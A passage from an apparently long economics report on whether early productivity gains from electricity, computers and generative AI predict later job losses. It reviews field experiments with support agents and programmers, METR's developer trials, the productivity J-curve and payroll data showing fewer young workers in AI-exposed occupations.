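In *Taking Technology to Task*, Gray (2013) scored occupations by the tasks they involved and compared US states that electrified at different rates between 1880 and 1940. She found that electrification reduced demand for middle-skilled jobs that needed dexterity, relative to both clerical or managerial work and work that mainly needed strength. In an earlier presentation of the paper, Gray (2012) gave the example of Illinois, where the average manufacturing worker had a craftsman's skills in 1880 and a machine operator's in 1940.

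Fiszbein and colleagues also found that the share of craftsmen fell where electricity was cheap. But the share of low-skilled production workers rose, which seems to contradict Goldin and Katz. This is probably because Fiszbein and colleagues group laborers with many machine operators. A factory that dismissed ten carriers and hired fifteen machine operators would count as having added five low-skilled workers. Together, the three studies suggest that the shares of carriers and craftsmen fell, while those of machine operators, clerks and, later, engineers rose.

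The effect of cheap electricity on employment depended on the size of local firms. Fiszbein and colleagues divided industries in each county by the average size of their firms in 1890. Where firms were small, cheap electricity raised output and employment by similar amounts, so output per worker barely changed until 1940. Where firms were large, output per worker rose quickly but employment grew little.

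Their explanation is that large firms' customers responded less to lower prices, and that these firms kept the savings as profit. They had no data on prices and used firm size instead, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. But if it is correct, an early gain in output per worker is partly a sign that sales have not kept up, and would therefore be a bad sign for employment.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

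In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US businesses had bought large numbers of computers, yet output per hour had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades before.

In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), Brynjolfsson reviewed several explanations for why computers seemed to have done little for productivity. Statisticians may have missed some benefits, such as withdrawing cash at midnight. Firms may have used computers to win customers from one another, which doesn't raise total output. Managers may have bought computers that weren't worth the money. Or the gains may have needed time to appear. Other economists pointed out that computers were only about 2% of the stock of business capital, too little to have a large effect. Only the delay and the small share of computers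 in business capital gave a reason to expect faster growth later.

*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) explains why the gains can take time. A manufacturer of medical products bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of goods. But its experienced workers kept following the old rule of avoiding stopping a machine to change products, and they made the new machines work much like the old ones. The company finally moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

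In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large US firms using data from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, adding computers raised a firm's output by about as much as the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. They attribute the difference to changes in how firms worked. Better-run firms may have bought more computers, but the result suggests that measuring only the first year can understate the later gain severalfold.

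National productivity growth eventually accelerated. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Part of the acceleration came from rapid progress in making computers, and part from industries that used them, such as retail and wholesale trade. In 1990, five years before the acceleration began, David had argued that the gains from computers could come late.

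The parallel with electricity was weaker after that. By David and Wright's account, the growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s, whereas the computer surge faded after about nine years. The economist Jack Triplett had already objected, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999), that the two technologies spread differently. Factories kept their steam engines and water wheels for decades after electric motors appeared, but computers became cheap so quickly that offices soon threw out their mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. So the cost of scrapping old equipment, which was central to David's account of electricity, can't explain much of the delay with computers.

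### Fewer workers and less output

The productivity surge did not reduce total employment. Between 1995 and 2004 the number of US employees outside farming rose from about 117 million to 131 million. The number in manufacturing fell from about 17 million to 14 million, but a recession and growing imports from China account for some of that decline.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, tried to isolate the role of computers by comparing manufacturing industries that invested heavily in them with those that didn't. They excluded computer makers, whose products were improving so quickly that they would have dominated the results. They found some evidence that output per worker grew faster in the computer-intensive industries, though not after the late 1990s. But output in these industries fell relative to the rest of manufacturing, and output per worker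 rose only because employment fell faster. If an industry's output falls by 10% and its employment by 15%, for example, output per worker rises by about 6%.

If computers had made these industries more efficient and lowered prices, customers should have bought more, or at least no less if demand was very inelastic. The fall in output therefore doesn't fit the usual account of automation. Something else, such as foreign competition, may have forced these industries to shrink and cut staff. Output per worker can rise even in a declining industry, so early gains need to be interpreted with caution.

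### The tasks that computers took over

The effect of computers is easier to see in what people did at work than in how many people worked. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers of the time could replace people in routine tasks, whose rules a programmer can write down, but could only help people who persuaded customers or managed teams.

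"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" combined official descriptions of occupations with data on US workers from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved faster from routine tasks to analysis and dealing with people. The researchers estimated that this change in tasks could explain about 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the effect came from changes within occupations, such as secretaries doing different work in 1998 than in 1970 under the same job title.

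This approach predicted which workers were at risk much better than a measure of early gains could have. As with spreadsheets, the same tool saved time for both clerks and professionals, but only the clerks' jobs were mostly routine. But the prediction depended on what machines could do staying the same. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task, and driverless taxis now do it.

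Employers also decide how to combine the tasks that remain. In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the same three economists studied a large bank that began processing digital images of checks instead of paper ones. In the department that handled deposits, software read many of the amounts that clerks used to type in, and the remaining jobs became narrower. In the department that dealt with problems such as overdrafts and stopped payments, clerks no longer had to pass paper checks around, so managers combined several specialized jobs into broader ones that required more skill. Both departments had the same technology and the same group of managers in charge. Measuring how much time digital images saved would not have shown which jobs would become narrower.

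### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how a useful technology can at first seem to lower productivity. To use it well, firms have to retrain people and redesign their procedures. Like building a factory, this work costs money now and brings returns later, but statisticians count most of it as an expense rather than output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the company's procedures around new software. We can value their redesign work at the $1 million in sales the company gives up each year. From the third year on, all 100 workers serve customers and produce 15% more than before.

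| Year | Services sold | Value of new procedures | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $11.5 million | None | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, which gives the curve its J shape. True productivity rises once, by 15%. Even the later figures are somewhat misleading, because part of the extra output is a return on $2 million of investment that the statistics never counted.

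Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of this effect for computers and software. They used stock prices to infer how much firms had invested in such unrecorded assets. After correcting for these assets, they estimated that the level of US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The method assumes that investors value these assets correctly, so the estimates would be too high if investors had overvalued firms that bought computers.

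The J-curve describes productivity, but employment can follow a different path. If the company in the example wants to keep its sales at $10 million while it reorganizes, it needs 110 workers: 100 to serve customers and ten to redesign the procedures. If sales are still $10 million in the third year, it needs only 87. Because the number of workers it needs rises before it falls, a researcher who stopped counting after two years would conclude that the software had created jobs.

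Current US figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is faster than the roughly 1.3% annual growth in the decade after 2004 but slower than growth during the computer surge. It is also at the low end of the range for the past two years, so it doesn't show an acceleration. Manufacturing productivity has grown much more slowly since 2005 than before, according to *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026) from ITIF, a think tank that wants a 25% tax credit for firms that adopt technologies such as AI.

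If firms are now putting a lot of unrecorded work into reorganizing around AI, true productivity growth is higher than 2.1%, and a surge may follow. But the measured figure could be the same today even if a surge never comes. The J-curve can explain weak productivity growth after the fact, but weak growth isn't evidence that a surge is coming.

### Reorganizing work around AI

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) applies the history of factory electrification to AI. It divides AI adoption into three stages, which can overlap within a company. In the first, augmentation, people use AI for single tasks and keep control of the work. In the second, automation, they delegate whole tasks to AI but leave the surrounding process unchanged. In the third, reconstruction, they redesign the process for AI.

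In software development, for example, AI first suggests code to a programmer. In the second stage, it writes and tests code for well-defined tasks while the programmer oversees it, so "automation" here includes work that people still check. In the third stage, AI agents plan and build the software, and people mainly decide what to build and edit the result. Rothschild and colleagues think programming is one of the first fields to show signs of this third stage.

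They expect the first two stages to bring limited gains, for the same reason a motor on an old line shaft did. A report that takes ten minutes to write instead of two hours may still wait a week for approval. Firms also hesitate to go further until they know who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and many store their data in forms that agents can't use reliably. These obstacles suggest that a firm could reach a reorganization threshold, where a new division of work becomes cheaper, and still not reorganize for years.

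Rothschild and colleagues leave open whether measured productivity will dip in the meantime or just grow slowly. They also warn that the first adopters' early gains may be one-time improvements, so projecting them forward as a growth rate would be a mistake.

The essay presents no new data, and all its authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI products. There is good evidence from electricity, and some from computers, for its claim that the largest productivity gains come after reorganization, but there is less for its view of employment. Rothschild and colleagues say many people will worry that disruption stops at the second stage, with slow growth and mass displacement, and they expect redesigned work to bring broader benefits. But US factories added labor while fitting electric motors into old layouts, and cut hours in the decade when unit drive became common. The 1920s show that productivity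 can surge without any growth in hours, but they don't prove that reconstruction will reduce employment, because the end of mass immigration and many other changes contributed to the cut in hours.

Rothschild and colleagues also expect new companies to force the change, because established ones have more to lose from redesigning a business that works. Electrification gives some support for this. Devine found that power companies had more success selling unit drive to firms building new factories than to firms that already had working equipment. If AI spreads the same way, the support desk's 100 agents could keep their drafting assistant and their 15% gain for years, then lose their jobs when a competitor that never hired agents takes the company's customers.

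## What the field experiments with generative AI measured

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) measured the 15% gain at the support desk in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US seller of business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. Their AI assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could ignore it. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

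The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. This staggered rollout let the researchers compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who didn't. They estimated a gain of 24% before adjusting for differences between agents. A small randomized pilot with about 50 workers gave results similar to the study's main estimate.

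Agents solved about two problems an hour before they had the assistant, and about 0.3 more with it. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The least skilled agents solved 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

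Some of the gain came from learning. During outages, agents who had used the software still worked faster than before they got it. The gain appeared mostly in the first month and stayed level after the second. That differs from the pattern Aghion and Bunel used, in which the gain rose from 14% to 25% within a few months.

A similar tool had a much smaller effect at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Half of them got an assistant that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often.

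One reason is that agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. But Ni and colleagues estimate that even using them in every chat would have shortened chats by only about 4%. The work also differed, since Alibaba's chats took about eight minutes and followed standard procedures, which left agents less to figure out. Customers of the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings became less satisfied, and more of them contacted support again. These agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant, which suggests that it disrupted how they handled several customers at once. So even within one occupation, an early gain depends heavily on the type of work and on who does it.

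### Writing, consulting and programming

Four other early studies shaped expectations about AI. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) tested ChatGPT on professional writing. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) tested GitHub Copilot on a small programming task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 with management consultants. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2026) combined three experiments that companies ran during ordinary work, starting in 2022.

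| Study | Design | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Online experiment, set tasks | 453 professionals | 40% less time, quality rated 18% higher |
| Peng and colleagues | Laboratory trial, one set task | 95 programmers | 55.8% less time |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Experiment at a consulting firm, set tasks | 758 consultants | 25% faster and better work on suitable tasks; 19 percentage points less likely to be right on an unsuitable one |
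| Cui and colleagues | Three field experiments, ordinary work | 4,867 developers | 26% more completed tasks |

The same gain looks smaller as a percentage of time saved than as an increase in output. Taking 55.8% less time means producing about 2.3 times as much per hour (1/0.442). But the programmers in that trial all wrote the same simple web server in JavaScript, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

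The field experiments are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less precise. Cui and colleagues measured developers' output by counting pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. They estimated that an AI coding assistant increased the number of pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

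In experiments with simple tasks, part of the gain may measure what the software can do alone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants may be submitting the AI's answer unchanged, which they call "passive pasting". A writer could save 40% of her time either by doing this or by improving a rough draft from the AI. The results would show the same saving in both cases, but an employer would still need her only in the second.

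The consultants' errors show that a person working with AI won't always catch its mistakes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the unsuitable task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, and many consultants followed its answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This is a reason to leave the decision to whichever is better, even if that means leaving out a person whose work the AI improved.

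### METR's two trials with experienced programmers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI for each one. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, nobody could appear more productive by splitting one piece of work into several.

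The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

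Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their projects so well that they learned little from it. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and much of the important knowledge about them was unwritten. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code.

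Although AI slowed the developers down, Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves on several of the same projects. The agents typically left out tests and documentation. A forecaster who looked only at the effect on developers would have found no early gain to extrapolate, and would have missed the evidence that AI could do part of the work alone.

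In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and by early 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

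METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

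For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. With AI, all ten take 78 hours instead of 100, a saving of 22%. If she submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

There were other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Work done with AI could also differ in quality from work done without it.

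METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and found a saving of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest. TFD got a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI would have helped these the most. This is a guess about people and tasks nobody observed, and TFD chose the assumptions to favor a large saving.

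METR could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks, as the early laboratory trials did, but the work would be less realistic. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, so their measurements may become less reliable.

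Surveys are easier to run than experiments but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Time saved on work people would not have done

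Some developers in the second trial also said that AI had changed which tasks they attempted. This makes it unclear what "time saved" means. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- The gain on old tasks is how much faster people can now do the work they did before AI.
- The gain on new tasks is how much longer their current work would have taken without AI.
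- The gain in value is how much more their work is now worth.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the time a task takes before and after AI, and x⁰ and x¹ the number of times a person does it. Adding up over all tasks,

gain on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰,

gain on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹.

If people divide their time so as to produce the most value, and value doubles when they do twice as much of everything, then

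gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.

The first measure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made easier. The last measure is too high because it assumes people would have done all their new work even without AI.

METR's example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. AI doesn't help with documents, which take an hour each. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer always spends four hours on each type of work. In the first case below, a pull request used to take an hour and now takes half an hour. In the second, it used to take five hours and now takes one.

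| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |
| Engineers needed for the old work, per 100 before | 75 | 60 |
| Engineers needed if one uses the gain on new tasks | 67 | 33 |

The last two rows, which are not in METR's example, apply the measures to replacement. In the second case, an employer who wants only the old work done needs only 60 of 100 engineers. A forecaster who relied on the gain on new tasks would predict that only 33 keep their jobs.

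Time saved can overstate the benefit of AI by any amount. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a *Formal Uplift* author began making apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Suppose such an app takes ten minutes with AI and would take 400 hours by hand, but its owner would have spent at most an hour on it. The time saved is almost 400 hours, while the benefit is worth no more than 50 minutes. Making the app with AI also replaces no programmer, because nobody would have paid one to make it.

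METR thinks a related problem inflates the economy-wide productivity gain that Anthropic calculated from Claude conversations. METR puts that calculated gain at about 17% in total. Claude may well save 80% of the time on the tasks people bring to it, but the calculation applies that saving to whole categories of work, such as translating documents. A translator may use Claude only for the paragraphs where it helps most, so it could save her much less time on the rest.

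The ranking of the three measures depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this even after using AI for weeks, so they may have shifted their time toward tasks on which it slowed them down. METR accepts that such errors could reverse the ranking.

Epoch AI, a research organization, measured new tasks directly. It had three language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change that 41 core contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By their estimates, 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 contained more than 24 hours of work, and 8% did a year later. No engineer could have done that much in a day without AI, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the contributors would have built less or built something else.

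### Trials of AI agents

Most of the experiments so far tested tools that help a person with each step. Trials of AI agents come closer to measuring what software can do without a person. The most useful trial for this purpose is a second field experiment at Alibaba, in August 2024, because it covers the same kind of job as the first. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer-service workers. For about half of them, an AI agent answered the simpler chats while the worker supervised and could take over. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

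The agent handled 11,069 chats and finished 35% without anyone taking over. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Software called in the worker for a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change |
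| Software called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 |

Only about 6% of all chats were simple enough for the agent, and it finished 35% of those alone, or roughly 2% of the total. A worker could watch each chat, so even these don't quite fit this report's definition of automation. Customers whose chats the agent finished gave lower ratings but came back with the same problem no more often than others, so the lower ratings are probably due to how the agent communicated.

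Workers made less effort with frustrated customers, replying more slowly and offering fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may have contributed, because the quality bonus for other chats didn't apply to the ones the AI agent could handle. If so, the company could improve the results without improving the AI.

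The average length of all chats, including those the agent took no part in, fell by 3.2%. This is the figure closest to an early gain, and it is small, like the 1.1% in the first Alibaba experiment. The 35% figure is more informative about replacement because it measures how often the agent needed help. Measuring that rate again for each new version, along with the share of chats simple enough for the agent, would show how quickly the software was getting closer to doing the work alone.

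*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study of coding agents at a single company, analyzed Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. The study was not randomized. It compared the number of pull requests merged by engineers who started using either agent in one week of January with a forecast based on colleagues who never used them. The users merged 24% more than forecast (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). All of these engineers could already use AI in their code editors, so this increase is on top of any gain from those tools.

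Earlier research on Cursor had found that gains in open-source projects disappeared within a few months. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those with suitable work may have started first. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for this by pretending that the agents had arrived three months earlier, and found no gain at that date. This makes it less likely that the users were already pulling ahead, but their work may still have changed in January. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents through GitHub.

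The size of a gain depends greatly on what researchers count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, though a single study typically used five. Demirer and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, they compared each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently. The last column shows how many developers would be needed if employers wanted only the output being measured.

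| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it | Developers needed for the same output, per 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 26 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 | 36 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 77 |

Releases are closest to what customers pay for, so the last row is the most sensible basis for a forecast, though a rough one because a release can contain more or less than it used to. Code completion alone increased commits by about 40%, which is within the range of effects consistent with Cui and colleagues' randomized experiments. No comparable set of large randomized experiments exists to check the estimates for the newer agents.

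### What the designs hold fixed

A forecaster who assumes that employers will need proportionally fewer workers would predict from a 15% gain that about 87 agents could do the work of 100. The studies hold several things fixed that would change in practice, and these changes would affect the forecast in different ways.

Who takes part in an experiment can bias a forecast based on it in either direction. METR's second trial lost the developers and tasks for which AI was most useful, which makes the forecast too low. The first Alibaba experiment included only agents in their first year. If new agents gain more than experienced ones, as in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, applying the Alibaba results to the whole staff would make the forecast too high. At Microsoft the participants selected themselves, so the results probably overstate the gain for everyone else. The choice of tasks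 has similar effects. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on AI in software engineering, concludes that gains are concentrated in well-defined tasks and among people who know less about the project.

If AI keeps improving, a forecast based on experiments with older models will be too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025, more than four years after most of the customer-support agents got the assistant. METR's first trial found that the tools of early 2025 slowed developers down, but within a year METR believed that developers were probably working faster with AI. A forecast based on the first trial would have been wrong even about whether AI speeds developers up or slows them down. Better models may also take over whole tasks.

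The forecast is also usually too low because people in all of these studies kept roughly the jobs they had and used AI within them. Firms that reorganize can save far more, as in the chain of three steps where the saving rose from 9% to 60% without any improvement in the AI. Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise AI agents while others handle the remaining chats. These supervisors might notice angry customers sooner, but they could lose the skills needed to help them. A company would need fewer people than the experiment suggests if it divided the work well, but might need more if it divided the work badly.

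Fixed prices bias the forecast the other way, toward exaggerated job losses. A trial with a few hundred workers doesn't change what customers pay, so it can't show how much more they would buy if prices fell. Most of these studies also measure output per worker without subtracting the cost of the software, and agents can be expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a news report on the heaviest AI user at Meta, whose use in one month could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. Employers won't keep using a tool that costs more than it saves, however large the gain per worker.

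Holding staffing fixed has the least predictable effect, because it hides what employers do with the saved time. Alibaba's second experiment lasted 17 days, and the company paid workers the same for chats its AI agent finished as for those they finished themselves, so nobody could have lost a job or much income. Over a longer period, a company can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of agents at contact centers leave each year. At that rate, a center with 100 agents would lose about five a month, and could get down to 87 in less than three months by not replacing them. It could also keep hiring and answer more questions, or hire beginners in place of experienced agents, because the assistant makes up for some of their inexperience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say a company might hire more beginners or look for AI that replaces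 agents altogether, but they had no data on whom the company they studied hired or what it paid them.

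## What happened to jobs where early gains were found

The experiments ended before anyone could see what employers did with the time AI saved. We now have more than three years of payroll records since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can look at what happened in customer support, software development, and writing and translation, where early trials found gains.

### Support agents, programmers and writers

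The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment at about 25,000 US firms that use the payroll company ADP. In its October 2026 update, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release, the next-youngest groups had shrunk a little, and older groups had grown. The number of customer service representatives had clearly fallen among those up to age 30 and grown among older workers. This age split didn't appear in jobs where language models can do less. Age made little difference among stock clerks, and the youngest group of home health aides grew the most.

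Among programmers of all ages, employment is still growing, but more slowly. Crane and Soto found that US employment growth in programming-intensive jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that trouble in the industries that employ programmers didn't explain the slowdown. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the growth rate nearly halved. TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, attributes the continued growth to demand for software, which AI raises by lowering prices and by helping developers improve their products and invent new ones.

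*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) uses software engineering as a test case because AI's capabilities are most advanced there. The employment figures support the claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers, but they can't yet support the claim that it won't, because for most of this period AI could finish much less software work alone than it can now.

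Freelance writers and translators seem to have done worse. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites research in which demand for their skills on online marketplaces fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine learning and chatbot development held steady or rose.

Stevens, who works at the spending-management company Ramp, used its records to study firms that hire freelancers. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Firms that had relied most on the marketplaces cut back most. For every dollar they cut, they spent only 3 cents more on AI, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

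These records probably overstate how much freelance work AI replaced. Stevens included only firms that bought freelance work in the first half of 2022, and ranked them by how much they bought that spring. A firm that hired a freelancer for one large project that spring would count as heavily exposed, and would probably have spent less three years later even without AI. The heaviest users had also spent more in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may have started falling before ChatGPT. The records also don't show whether firms gave the work to their own employees instead.

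| Work | Early gain | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15% more problems solved per hour | US employment fell up to age 30 and rose above it |
| Software development | 26% more tasks completed | US employment grew more slowly, and fell among the youngest |
| Writing and translation | 40% less time on writing tasks | Demand for freelancers fell by 20% to 50% |

The largest gain in this table goes with the largest loss, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The last row also covers freelancers, while the others cover employees. A freelancer often sells a single task, so if software can write a product description, the client may need nothing else from the writer. An employee usually has other work to do. The support row also doesn't follow the same people throughout, because most of the agents in the original study worked in the Philippines and US payroll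 records don't include them.

### The gap among young workers

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has the most detailed evidence on employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use ADP and found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

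Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers left their employers less often than before, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

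Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran regressions across more than 600 occupations. The first two columns of results below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The last two use Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. They show the difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more automated use or more complementary use, holding the other kind and total use constant. All figures are percentage points of employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026.

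| Age | Most exposed fifth, no controls | Most exposed fifth, controlling for education | More automated use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The way people used AI was more informative about employment than how much they used it. Automated use was associated with a clear decline in employment among workers up to age 30. Complementary use was associated with roughly flat employment among young workers and slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Total use had no clear link with young workers' employment once the regression included both kinds of use (−2.9 points, standard error 1.8).

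But this doesn't test whether early use predicts later employment, because the usage data in the table date from early 2025, more than two years after the period begins. The study's alternative usage data are even more recent. Some of the link could also arise because teams with few junior staff hand more work to AI.

### Other reasons for the gap

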